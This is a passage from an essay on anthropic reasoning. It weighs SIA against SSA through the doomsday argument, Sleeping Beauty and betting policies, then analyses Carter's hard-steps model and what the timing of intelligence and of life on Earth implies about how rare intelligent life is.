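Olum also considers a radioactive nucleus found in a laboratory. Its age is no guide to how much longer it will last, yet Gott's reasoning would make you expect an early decay. That reasoning leaves out the fact that long-lived nuclei are more likely to be around when someone looks. Correcting for this gives the right answer, and the correction has the same form as the SIA weighting. But the example does not show that SIA is right about the people in a hypothetical longer future, because they may never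 exist, whereas both the short-lived and the long-lived nuclei really existed.

### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

Bostrom devised his Adam and Eve cases to show how extreme SSA's conclusions can be. In the first, Eve worries about becoming pregnant, since a child would lead to the couple's expulsion from Eden and to billions of descendants. A serpent tells her that she almost certainly won't conceive, because if she did, she and Adam would be the first two of billions of people, which would be an astonishing coincidence.

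Lazy Adam is a more extreme case. Adam is tired of hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, and he sits down to wait for it. Ordinarily the chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000. Suppose a child would bring the eventual population to two billion. If the deer appears, Adam is certain to be among the first two people. If it doesn't, the probability that he is among them is one in a billion. Multiplying the initial odds of about 1 to 10,000 by a billion gives 100,000 to 1 in favour of the deer. In a third case, Eve uses the same method to "choose" the top card of a deck that Adam has already shuffled, as though she could change the past.

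Bostrom defends SSA against the charge that it gives Adam magical powers. To Adam, his resolution is a sign that a deer will come, but it doesn't cause the deer to come, just as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it. We know that billions of people came after Adam, so we can say that the trick would have failed if he had tried it. Adam can't conclude that because he doesn't know that we exist. He is reasonable but wrong, and Bostrom compares him to the prisoners in the Dungeon's ten red cells, who follow a good rule but are unlucky.

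The defence works against the charge of magic, but the comparison with the Dungeon is weaker. In the Dungeon, ninety of every hundred prisoners who guess blue are right. If ten thousand Adams in ten thousand Edens tried the trick, a deer would appear for about one of them. Everyone with Adam's evidence who followed the rule would face those odds. Olum thinks it simpler to conclude that the reasoning behind both Adam's hunting and the doomsday argument is wrong. He notes that Leslie, who defends the doomsday argument, accepts that it fails when the experiment is repeated many times and rejects repeated betting as a guide in such cases.

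### One shift in the odds, and two places to put it

The presumptuous philosopher and the doomsday argument are closely related. In God's Coin Toss, learning the room number shifts the odds towards heads by a factor of a hundred under both SIA and SSA, which differ only in their starting odds. If the factor were a trillion, an SIA user would reason like the presumptuous philosopher before seeing the number, and an SSA user would reason like the doomsayer after seeing it.

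Most people would like even odds on both occasions, but nobody who obeys Bayes' rule and accepts that factor can have them. Compromise doesn't help much, because with a factor of a trillion, your odds must be at least a million to one, for or against, on one of the two occasions, whatever odds you start with.

Bostrom tried to solve this problem by redefining the reference class. He and Ćirković explain that the class could consist of moments in observers' lives, and could change with what you know at each moment. People who know their birth rank then need not include people with different knowledge in their class, so they can reject the doomsday argument without accepting SIA.

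Carlsmith replies with a pair of examples. In the first, God tosses a coin and creates one person in a red jacket on heads, or one in red and a million in blue on tails. You can stay at even odds after seeing that your jacket is red by limiting the reference class to people who know they are wearing red. But suppose God instead creates a million people in red on heads, and a million on tails of whom only one wears red. If you see red now, you should be almost sure of heads. Bostrom agrees, since he thinks testing theories about a very large universe depends on inferences like this one. Yet with the limited class, seeing red is certain on both outcomes, so you would stay at even odds. Bostrom would need a different class for each example, although the only difference is the number of other people in red. This objection is strong because he seems to have no basis for switching classes except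 the answer he wants.

Olum's case for SIA begins with two versions of the coin toss on which everyone agrees. In both, a large pool of volunteers waits in separate rooms. In the first, the experimenter picks ten at random on heads and a thousand on tails, so being picked is evidence for tails, and you reach the same answers as under SIA. In the second, she has promised to include you however the coin lands, so being picked is no evidence, and you reach the same answers as under SSA. The disagreement is over which version being born resembles. Olum chooses the first because the reasoning in the second isn't open to everyone who is picked. At most ten people can be guaranteed a place on heads, so if the coin lands tails, the other 990 have no such guarantee and cannot reason as you do, whereas everyone God creates is in the same position.

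Olum also describes a case in which tails creates ten billion people and heads creates N. If N is zero, you can be sure of tails because you exist. As N falls to zero, the probability of heads falls smoothly to zero under SIA, but under SSA it stays at 1/2 until N = 1 and then drops to zero at N = 0. Olum considers this jump a defect. An opponent can accept it, since zero is the only value of N for which heads creates no observers, and can add that God's Coin Toss has no pool of people waiting to exist.

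Olum agrees that the presumptuous philosopher is right if the two theories have equal prior probabilities, but he suggests that they may not. If a stranger asks for a dollar and promises to give you ten tomorrow, you will probably refuse. If he promises ten million instead, you will still refuse, so your confidence that he will pay must fall at least as fast as the sum he promises grows. Perhaps the prior probability of theories of very large universes should likewise shrink in proportion to the size they propose.

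Bostrom and Ćirković find this unconvincing. They say that scientists prefer theories with fewer independent assumptions, not less matter, and that cosmologists readily accept an enormous universe. The penalty also fails for T3 and T4, which agree on size and differ only in how many observers they contain. Olum could penalise theories for the number of observers instead, but that would cancel SIA and bring back the doomsday argument that SIA was meant to remove. This reply succeeds against the penalty, but Olum could still accept that the philosopher is right, a position Carlsmith takes seriously.

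### Sleeping Beauty

The same dispute arises with only one person. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) traces the two main answers to the philosophers Adam Elga, who argued for 1/3 in 2000, and David Lewis, who defended 1/2 a year later. Halfers say Beauty knew she would wake whatever happened, so she learns nothing new by waking. Thirders point out that in a thousand runs of the experiment she would wake about 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails, so a third of her awakenings follow heads.

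The answers match the two rules if each awakening counts as an observer. Under SIA, tails gets twice the weight because it produces two awakenings, so the probability of heads is 1/3. Under SSA, with Beauty's awakenings as the reference class, it stays at 1/2. If she then learns it is Monday, the thirder's probability of heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and that of the halfer who follows SSA rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But the experimenters don't need the coin until Monday night, so they could toss it after telling her. That halfer would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed will land heads, which is the same problem as in Adam's case but with a less extreme probability.

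*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer position, which it describes as the second most supported after the thirder position. It argues that if Beauty uses Bayes' rule to move from 1/2 to 1/3, she must treat waking as less than certain on heads, even though the experiment guarantees that she wakes. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) takes the other side, using an outsider called Prince Probability who lowers his credence in heads to 1/3 when he meets Beauty awake. If he visits on one of the two days at random, he will find her awake with probability 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails, so Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of 1/3.

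These arguments use different evidence. Beauty is certain to wake at some point, but she is not certain to be awake today if "today" could have been a Tuesday after heads. The halfer can reply that the visitor could have found her asleep, while Beauty could never have found herself asleep. So the question is again whether someone may treat her own presence as something that might not have happened.

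Carlsmith finds one argument for 1/3 especially persuasive because it assumes so little. If Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, she should give 1/4 to each of the four combinations of coin and day. If she then learns that the combination is not heads and Tuesday, the other three are still equally likely, so the probability of heads is 1/3. A halfer who rejects this has to say that ruling out an awakening is different from never having planned it. But if tails brings a trillion awakenings instead of two, the same reasoning makes Beauty a trillion to one confident of tails, like the presumptuous philosopher. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* turns this kind of argument into a general defence of SIA, arguing that many of its odd results follow from premises that are very hard to deny.

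### Choosing a policy instead of a probability

Betting looks like a way to decide between the answers. Say Beauty is offered a bet at each awakening that pays her $10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $10 if it landed tails. If she is a halfer, she thinks the bet is fair and accepts. Over many experiments, she wins $10 half the time and loses $20 the other half, because she wakes and bets twice when the coin lands tails. She loses an average of $5 per experiment. If she is a thirder, she insists on a payout of $20 for heads and breaks even on average.

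But a halfer can avoid the loss if she reasons that on tails she will make the same choice on both days. The bet would then cost her twenty dollars, so she too will ask for twenty if the coin lands heads. A thirder who reasons the same way overcorrects. She gives heads 1/3 and expects to lose twenty dollars with probability 2/3, so she demands forty dollars and turns down profitable bets. Which bets Beauty should accept therefore depends on whether she counts the losses from both days together, as well as on her probability for heads.

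According to the essay *Anthropics*, SIA leads to the best policy when you count only what your own act causes. SSA does so when you also count what your copies will do, provided that the reference class contains only observers with exactly your evidence. The essay finds no standard theory of choice that yields the best policy if the class is any wider. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* disputes the use of such tests. It points out that a series of bets over time can lead to a sure loss even for someone who combines that narrow class with evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the act you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen. It also suggests that beliefs may rest on basic principles about evidence and need no justification from betting.

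Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, drops the probability question. He observes that people who use SIA and people who use SSA can make all the same decisions while calculating different probabilities. He therefore looks directly for the best decision, given that people in identical positions will decide alike.

In God's Coin Toss, for example, suppose that before anyone sees a room number, each person can buy a ticket that pays one dollar if the coin landed tails. If everyone buys at a price of x dollars, ten people each lose x on heads and a thousand people each gain 1 − x on tails. People who want the largest total gain should buy at any price up to 99 cents, which matches the probability of tails under SIA. People who want the largest average gain per person should pay no more than 50 cents, which matches the probability under SSA.

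If the ticket is instead offered only to people who know they are in the first ten rooms, ten people buy it on either outcome, so those who care about the total will pay up to 50 cents. Those who care about the average should pay no more than about one cent, because ten winners among a thousand people barely raise the average, while ten losers are the whole population. They bet as if they accepted the doomsday argument, but they do so because they care about the average, and they need not believe that the small world is more likely.

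Armstrong's approach also explains why the presumptuous philosopher can seem both right and foolish. If philosophers everywhere bet on the crowded universe, nearly everyone who could ever place the bet will win, but in half of the possible universes everyone loses. How much weight to give each of these proportions is a question about values. Carlsmith worries that people who ask how common intelligence is may simply want to know, with no bet in mind. The approach can't answer them. It also needs a prior for the coin or the theories, so anyone unsure of that prior will also be unsure which policy to adopt.

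### Waiting for a better theory

Every rule gives an answer that most people find unacceptable, so one response is to refuse to update on one's existence until someone finds a better theory. Carlsmith calls the missing theory "Anthropic Theory X", after the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the ideal theory of population ethics, which Parfit never found. Carlsmith doubts that Anthropic Theory X exists, because the answers people want and those they reject often come from the same reasoning applied to smaller and larger numbers.

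Refusing to update when you wake in one of God's rooms is not entirely neutral either, because keeping heads at 1/2 is the SSA answer. Learning that your room number is low will then move you from 1/2 to 99 per cent. You can consistently refuse this update only if you never assigned a probability to being in those rooms.

Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that there is no rationally compelling way to assign probabilities to purely self-locating claims, such as which of several observers you are, and that in practice such numbers merely reflect our goals. Her argument makes refusing to assign these probabilities a coherent and principled position, but it rules out much more than the doomsday argument. For example, a prisoner in the Dungeon would have no rational obligation to favour blue.

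Rejecting SSA might also make cosmological theories harder to test. Bostrom's main scientific argument for SSA is that in a large enough universe somebody makes every possible observation, even on theories that get the strength of gravity wrong. To test those theories, scientists have to ask how probable it was that *they* would observe what they did. Adlam accepts that her conclusion may undermine some reasoning about multiverses and about whether we live in a simulation. Someone who rejects the doomsday argument but keeps these other inferences needs a rule for telling them apart.

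A more modest form of waiting is to report a range, such that before the experiment the probability of T1 lies between one in a trillion and one half. This works for any decision you would make the same way across the whole range. For other decisions you still need a policy, and declining to bet is one option, with its own drawbacks.

Surveying philosophers won't settle the matter either. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* includes Sleeping Beauty, with one-half and one-third as the choices. In the accompanying article, *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers decline to claim that such results are a guide to the truth, because it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

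Much of the discomfort comes from conclusions that seem too strong for their evidence. But if an experimenter drew either one person or a trillion people from a vast pool, and you were among those drawn, nobody would object to your being extremely confident that a trillion were drawn. Such odds trouble people only when they are inferred from the fact that someone exists. The disagreement is therefore about whether existing resembles being drawn from a pool, and the feeling that the odds are too extreme doesn't help settle it.

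The conflict between SIA and SSA also causes unease. It is better evidence that something is wrong, because the two rules cannot both be right where they disagree, but it does not show which one to give up.

Defenders of SSA can't dismiss intuition entirely, since the Dungeon's appeal rests on it. But wanting even odds both before and after seeing the room number violates Bayes' rule, so at least one widely shared intuition about these cases is mistaken. A conflict with known frequencies deserves more weight than a conflict with intuition. Nearly everyone who shared Adam's expectation of a deer would be disappointed, whether one counts people or Edens. This is evidence against SSA with a reference class that includes all his possible descendants, but not against SSA with a class limited to people in Adam's position. With that narrower class, our existence is no evidence for a higher p as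 long as someone like us is bound to exist either way, whereas under SIA our existence strongly favours a higher p.

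## The late arrival of intelligence on Earth

The existence of intelligence on Earth is almost no evidence under SSA of how common intelligence is, but the date it arrived can be evidence. Carter's 1983 argument that intelligence is rare starts from that date and compares three lengths of time. The intrinsic time is the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like Earth if the planet stayed habitable forever. The arrival time is how long evolution took here. The habitable window is the whole period during which Earth can support life.

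Nobody knows the intrinsic time. Carter put the arrival time at about 5 billion years and the window at about 10 billion, the Sun's lifetime as an ordinary hydrogen-burning star, so the two agree to within a factor of two. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the rest of his reasoning in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The intrinsic time depends on mutation and selection, and the window depends on nuclear fusion in the Sun. Carter took these processes to be unrelated, so there is no reason to expect the intrinsic time to match the window.

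If the intrinsic time is much shorter than the window, intelligence should normally appear early, and we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter could think of no particular reason for a long delay. If the intrinsic time is close to the window, our arrival date is unsurprising, but two unrelated processes happen to take about the same time, which he thought much less plausible from the start. The remaining possibility is that the intrinsic time is much longer than the window. Most planets then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the few where it does evolve, it probably does so after a good part of the window has passed, as happened on Earth.

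Carter therefore concluded that the intrinsic time is probably far longer than the window. If it were a thousand times longer and intelligence depended on a single chance event, about one suitable planet in a thousand would produce intelligence in time.

### What the conclusion depends on

A simple calculation shows how much of this comes from the date. Suppose intelligence needs one chance event, with the same small probability every year and an average wait of T. Recent climate models leave Earth about 1.1 billion years of habitability, so take an arrival time t of 4.4 billion years and a window W of 5.5 billion. Among planets that succeed within the window, the probability density for success at time t is:

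[(1/T) × e^(−t/T)] / [1 − e^(−W/T)]

The date when intelligence arose on Earth is strong evidence against a short intrinsic time, T. The date is about 600 times as probable if T is enormous as if T is half a billion years, and about 15 times as probable as if T is one billion years. But it is only 1.4 times as probable if T is enormous as if T is 5.5 billion years, the length of the window. The choice between 5.5 billion years and a time a trillion times longer therefore depends almost entirely on the prior.

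Carter's prior was very broad. With a log-uniform prior up to 10^10 billion years, about 95 per cent of the posterior lies above 10 billion years. If the prior stops at 100 billion years, that share falls to about 65 per cent. So if someone has a biological reason to think T can't be astronomically long, they can accept everything Carter says about the date and still doubt that intelligence is very rare.

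The argument also works only if the two timescales are independent. In 1999 the astrophysicist Mario Livio suggested that they may not be, because complex life on land needs an ozone layer, and the time a planet takes to form one may depend on how its star evolves. If so, a match between the arrival time and the star's lifetime would be less of a coincidence.

The third premise is SSA. Carter's later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) says explicitly that we should think of ourselves as a random sample from comparable intelligent observers at other places and times. In the formula above, SSA corresponds to dividing by 1 − e^(−W/T), the probability of success within the window. This division removes any penalty for a T so long that success almost never happens.

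### The arithmetic of hard steps

In Carter's model, evolution has to pass through several essential steps to produce intelligence, some easy and some hard. A step is hard if its expected waiting time is longer than the time the planet stays habitable. Easy steps happen soon after they become possible, so only the hard ones affect the odds of intelligence evolving.

If a hard step has an average wait of T₁, the probability that it happens within time t is 1 − e^(−t/T₁), which is close to t/T₁ when t is much smaller than T₁. For n hard steps that must happen in order, the probability of finishing them all by time t is:

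P(t) ≈ t^n / (n! × T₁ × T₂ × … × Tₙ)

The n! is there because only one of the n! possible orders will do. *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?* makes this point against Carter's original formula, which treated the steps as independent and so overestimated the chance of success. For seven steps, the correction makes success about 5,000 times less likely. It makes no difference to the timing, however. Dividing P(t) by P(W) gives the share of successful planets that finish by time t:

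P(t) / P(W) = (t/W)^n

The n! and all the waiting times cancel. The mean finishing time under this distribution is n/(n + 1) of the window. Each hard step takes W/(n + 1) on average, and the average time left at the end is the same.

When a series of steps must be completed before a deadline, a harder step can take no longer than an easier one in the attempts that succeed. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, illustrates this with five locks that someone must pick in order, by trial and error, within one hour. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. About one attempt in ten thousand succeeds. In those attempts, the average times are 0.0096, 0.075, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, with another 0.24 hours left at the end. The two easy locks take about their usual time. The 10-hour and 100-hour locks take the same time because any attempt in which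 either took much longer has already failed. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take no longer in the successful attempts.

The lengths of the gaps between hard steps can therefore only help show how many steps there were, not how hard they were.

The model assumes that each step is permanent, but an asteroid could wipe out the organisms that had achieved it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligence would then be more likely to evolve on planets that completed the steps quickly, before a disaster could undo their progress, so Carter's formula would undercount the hard steps. They expect this effect to be small at plausible rates of catastrophe. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* suggests that disasters could also speed up the hard steps.

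### How many hard steps fit Earth's history

In 1983 Carter thought Earth was about halfway through its habitable window. One hard step would put the average arrival of intelligence at 1/2 of the window and two would put it at 2/3, so he concluded that there had been one or two. Climate models have since shortened the window. The Sun brightens as it ages, and long before it burns out it will make Earth too hot for complex life or deprive plants of carbon dioxide. Mills and colleagues estimate that humans arrived 70 to 80 per cent of the way through the revised window, which allows for more hard steps.

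Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, worked out what the time remaining implies. As Shulman and Bostrom report, he found that with 1.1 billion years left and seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of planets that produce intelligence would do so as early as Earth did. With a window of 5.5 billion years, the formula gives:

(4.4 / 5.5)^7 = 0.8^7 ≈ 0.21

The same calculation for other values of n gives:

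| Hard steps | Average time left when intelligence appears | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 billion years | 80% |
| 2 | 1.83 billion years | 64% |
| 4 | 1.10 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 billion years | 21% |
| 12 | 0.42 billion years | 7% |
| 20 | 0.26 billion years | 1% |

Four hard steps match Earth's remaining time exactly, and four was also Watson's (2008) best guess. Carter's later paper favoured five or six, and another analysis could not exclude twelve. The date when intelligence arrived is good evidence against dozens of hard steps, but it can't distinguish well between two and seven. It also isn't evidence that there were any hard steps, since the formula assumes them.

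The dates of earlier transitions could provide a further check. Hanson found about five roughly equal periods between major changes in the fossil record. After allowing for gaps in that record, he settled on seven to nine hard steps about 0.3 billion years apart. This supports the model only weakly, because the predicted intervals have a standard deviation at least three-quarters as large as their mean, so quite uneven spacing would have fitted too. Hanson also notes that the first large complex cells appear in the record at about the time the atmosphere filled with oxygen, so the fossils may date a change in the environment rather than a lucky innovation. His spacing also implies that Earth has only about 0.3 billion habitable years left, well short of 1.1 billion, though he allows that something other than the Sun, such as runaway glaciation, could end habitability sooner.

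### From the dates to the odds

Most earlier work assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) instead chose the transitions in advance and estimated how long each should be expected to take. The candidate transitions were the origin of life, the origin of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants), sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence.

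In the model, each transition has a constant probability per unit of time once the previous one has happened. The adjusted likelihood of a set of expected waiting times is the probability of the dates on Earth divided by the probability that all the transitions happen within the window. As the expected times grow without limit, this likelihood approaches n!/L^n, where n is the number of transitions and L is the length of the window. It stays above zero because observers who could not have existed without a transition will find it in their past, however improbable it was.

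In the main calculations, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and remains habitable for 5.2 billion years in all. Life appeared 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes 1.8 billion years ago and sex 1.2 billion years ago. The prior for each transition's expected time is log-uniform, with a range from about the division time of a fast-growing bacterium to 10^10 billion years. The table shows the model's probability that the chance of completing all the transitions on a planet like Earth exceeds various levels.

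| Transitions included | Above 1%, before the dates | Above 1%, after | Above 10^-12, after | Above 10^-24, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 5.9% | 30% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

The observable universe has about 10^24 stars. With all four transitions included, the model therefore gives an 89 per cent probability that the odds per star are too low for us to expect intelligent life to arise around even one of them.

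The dates remove nearly all the probability from fast transitions, much as in the one-step calculation, but only the prior determines how the remaining probability is divided between waits of 100 billion years and waits of a billion billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this, and they calculate how far the upper limit on transition times would have to fall to change the answer. With three transitions, a limit of about 40 billion years per transition leaves 10 per cent of the posterior probability on a chance of success above one in ten. A limit of about 16 billion years leaves half of it on a chance above 1 per cent.

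They consider such limits unreasonably low, because a transition might need a rare combination of parts. If N independent two-way choices must all come out right together, the expected wait grows as 2^N, so sixty choices multiply it by about 10^18. Their example is a protein with 300 links, which has more than 10^285 possible shapes. Searching them at random would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. Most real proteins fold within seconds, because natural selection has favoured sequences that are guided towards the right shape, but before life began there was no such selection. The example is a reason to take very long waits seriously, but it also shows that counting combinations can greatly overestimate the wait if an unnoticed process narrows the search. Much of the confidence in the last column of the table therefore comes from ending the prior at 10^10 billion years.

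Changes to the fossil dates make less difference. Even if eukaryotes arose 3 billion years ago, the expected wait could still be more than 1,000 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also replaced the exact dates for the origins of life and eukaryotes with wide ranges. The model then gave a 16 per cent probability that the chance of both happening in time was above 1 per cent, so it still favoured rarity, though less strongly.

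### A schedule set by the environment

Carter had dismissed a short intrinsic time because he knew of no reason for a long delay. Mills and colleagues, a team of geobiologists and astronomers, propose a reason. They argue that for most of Earth's history, its surface could not have supported humans or some of their essential predecessors, such as the first animals. The most important missing condition was oxygen, which the air has held in sufficient amounts for creatures like us only in about the last 800 million years. In this account, there may be no hard steps. Each innovation followed in reasonable time once the environment allowed it, and we find ourselves late in Earth's history because the planet was not fit for humans earlier.

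They claim to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, in which something like humans was a more predictable outcome than Carter believed, but they do not claim to have refuted his model.

One reply is that the environmental account still leaves a coincidence to explain. Geology is no more obviously connected to the Sun's lifetime than biology is, so it is unclear why oxygen took nearly all of the window to build up, rather than a hundredth of it or a hundred times as long. This reply has some merit, but it is weaker than Carter's original point. He could be almost completely ignorant about how long an unknown biochemical accident takes, whereas the time needed to oxidise an ocean's iron and fill an atmosphere with oxygen is uncertain over a much smaller range. If a reasonable prior for that time spans three orders of magnitude, one of which matches the window, the coincidence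 lowers the environmental account's likelihood by a factor of about three.

Even if the timing of intelligence on Earth depended on oxygen, intelligence could still be rare. Oxygenation might usually take longer than a planet has, and Earth might have been unusually quick. There could also be hard steps after oxygenation, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested with a model in which land vertebrates could not evolve until 800 million years ago and intelligence could not evolve until they had. Both transitions then look fast, and the model gives much more weight to short waits. Yet over 60 per cent of the posterior still falls on rates that would produce intelligence on fewer than one in 10^12 such planets. This model uses the same very broad prior as the original, so someone who rejects that prior will find this result no more convincing.

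*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends Carter's approach against this and other alternatives. One alternative is a long chain of innovations, each of which takes time but leads predictably to the next. This would explain why evolution was slow, but the delays would average out over many innovations, so the total would be much the same on every planet and its closeness to the Sun's lifetime would again be a coincidence. The paper also argues that hard steps give the simplest explanation for the absence of visible civilisations elsewhere. That supports the hard steps model, but it is astronomical evidence and doesn't show that hard steps are needed to explain the dates on Earth.

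### Which steps might have been hard

Mills and colleagues compared the candidates in eight publications. All eight included the origin of life and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* or an equivalent, such as civilisation. Six included complex cells, five included oxygen-producing photosynthesis, and four included multicellular animals. To qualify, a step must usually have happened only once. Eyes evolved perhaps forty separate times, so evolving an eye can't be very hard.

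A step that appears to have happened once may still have been easy, because other lineages may have taken it and died out. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler tried to deal with this in 1986 by counting only traits that depend on many genes, since these should leave traces in a lineage's descendants even if the trait itself is lost. That doesn't help if the whole lineage died out. The first group to succeed may also have stopped others from following. Shulman and Bostrom raise this possibility for human-level intelligence, because humans have become the dominant tool-users and driven many species to extinction.

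In a September 2026 preprint, *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues look for hard steps by asking what kind of problem evolution had to solve. They pick out two, the genetic code and symbolic language. Carter had proposed much the same pair in 1983, the genetic code and the last breakthrough in brain development.

The genetic code matches short sequences in DNA and RNA to the amino acids that make up proteins. A cell needs proteins to read the code, and it makes those proteins by reading the code. Prokopenko and colleagues call such a problem an algorithmic bottleneck. It has three elements: a set of symbols, machinery that interprets them, and a loop in which the symbols help to specify the machinery. The code C specifies the interpreter I, so I = f(C), and the resulting organism preserves and copies the code, so C = g(I). Evolution has to reach a pair that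 satisfies both equations at once. Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to argue that the route to such a pair may be unstable, so that a population that strays slightly from it moves further away.

They present the link to the rarity of technological societies as a conjecture. Their analysis gives a reason why the two transitions might be harder than others, but it does not estimate how long either would take. A narrow path is quick to find if enough populations try it, and early Earth's chemistry may have allowed an immense number of attempts. So the analysis does not show that either transition would normally take longer than 5.5 billion years.

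The dates fit these two steps passably well. With two hard steps, 64 per cent of successful planets would finish as early as Earth. But if the second happened about now, the first could have happened at any time before it with equal probability. The chance that it would fall within the first 0.4 billion years, by which time life had appeared, is about one in ten. The mismatch is mild, and it would disappear if the genetic code were an easy step. (The early start of life raises questions of its own about how hard life is to begin.)

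Timing also limits how many hard steps can have occurred in our recent past. If there were seven hard steps and the last has only just happened, the chance that any of the other six fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that this period contained at most one hard step.

### Evidence that would separate the models

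The strongest evidence against the view that a transition was hard would be a second, independent case of it. If biologists found organisms unrelated to all other known life, or a separate origin of complex cells, it would become very improbable that the step typically takes an extremely long time. Observers will always find one success in their own ancestry, however hard the step was, but this selection effect would not explain a second success outside it.

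Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that some puzzles about the origins of life and eukaryotes will have no solution except a very rare accident. One is how the first organisms evolved machinery for correcting copying errors when, without such machinery, errors would destroy the instructions for building it. Laboratory work would also count against the model if it showed that life could easily get past these obstacles.

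If Mills and colleagues are right that the environment set the timing, each major group should have appeared fairly soon after the oxygen, temperature and nutrients it needed. A gap of a billion years between suitable conditions and the first complex cells would instead point to a hard step. A short gap is less decisive, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where every step succeeded in time, and even a rare step can happen quickly on such a planet. Other planets would provide better evidence, because our existence did not depend on what happened there. If astronomers found that oxygen-rich atmospheres were common on old rocky planets, that would be strong evidence that photosynthesis of our kind is not a hard step.

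Red dwarfs, small dim stars that make up about three-quarters of ordinary stars, offer another test. They can last around a trillion years, some 200 times as long as Earth's window. If their planets are otherwise as suitable as ours, each has a chance of success about 200^n times as high. That is 40,000 times for two hard steps and 1.6 billion times for four. Almost all observers would then live around red dwarfs, and we do not. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes those planets at least 10,000 times less hospitable. If, as in the environmental account, most suitable planets succeed whatever their lifetime, finding ourselves near a star like the Sun is only about a one-in-ten surprise. Proof that red dwarf planets are habitable would therefore count heavily against hard steps. The prediction does depend on including observers in the very distant future in the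 reference class, since the universe is only about 14 billion years old. (The "grabby aliens" argument about expanding civilisations starts from the same puzzle.)

### The same dates under SIA

SIA removes Carter's third premise. A hypothesis on which success is rare now loses weight in exact proportion. In the one-step model, this cancels the division by the probability of success and leaves:

(1/T) × e^(−t/T)

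This is largest when T equals t, the time evolution actually took. The table gives each rule's likelihoods relative to its own highest value.

| Average wait, T | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion years | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 1 billion years | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 4.4 billion years | 0.64 | 1 |
| 10 billion years | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 100 billion years | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 billion years | 1 | 0.01 |
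| A million billion years | 1 | 0.00001 |

Both rules count heavily against a short wait, and Shulman and Bostrom explain why this holds even under SIA. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, there would be more civilisations but fewer that arrived as late as ours. SIA therefore favours intermediate difficulty, where evolution typically takes several billion years but often produces intelligence before a planet's window closes. At T = 4.4 billion years, 71 per cent of suitable planets would do so.

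The prior matters much less under SIA than under SSA. Lowering the upper limit of the log-uniform prior from 10^10 billion years to 100 billion years reduces the probability that T exceeds 10 billion years from about 36 per cent to about 33 per cent under SIA. Under SSA, the same change reduces it from 95 per cent to 65 per cent.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found the same pattern in their own model and accept that SIA, if correct, could greatly undermine their conclusion. They set SIA aside because of its other consequences, such as near certainty that the universe is enormous. FNC gives the same result as SIA here, and FIC gives the same result as SSA in a large enough universe. Anyone undecided between these rules should be much less confident that intelligence is rare than the 2021 figures suggest.

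SIA also affects the choice between hard steps and a schedule set by the environment. Suppose intelligence arises on one suitable planet in ten under the environmental account and on one in 10^12 under a version with hard steps, and that both predict equally well when it arises. An SIA user would favour the environmental account by 10^11 to one without any geological evidence. Under SSA, only evidence from geology, biology and other planets can settle the choice.

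## The early start of life on Earth

Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable, and many people take this as a sign that life starts easily. If the neutrality claim is right, the mere existence of life here is not evidence for this, but the date might be, because life could have started later. However, observers need time to evolve. If they always need about four billion years, nobody will find that life began recently on their own planet, so a fairly early start is guaranteed even if life is extremely rare.

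### How much the date can show

Suppose life begins on planets like the young Earth at a constant rate λ per billion years, so that the average wait is 1/λ. The probability density for a start at time t_a is λe^(−λ t_a). Observers alive at time t_now can only find that life began before t_now, so we divide by the probability that it did:

L(λ) = λ e^(−λ t_a) / [1 − e^(−λ t_now)]

Take t_a as 0.5 billion years and t_now as 4.5 billion. When λ is tiny, the formula reduces to 1/t_now, or 0.222. On the rare planets where such an unlikely event has happened, it is equally likely to have happened at any time so far. The likelihood is highest when λ is very close to 1/t_a, or two per billion years, where it equals 1/(e × t_a), or 0.736. The best-fitting rate therefore beats an arbitrarily tiny one by:

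t_now / (e × t_a) = 4.5 / (2.718 × 0.5) ≈ 3.3

If life began at 0.3 billion years, the ratio is about 5.5.

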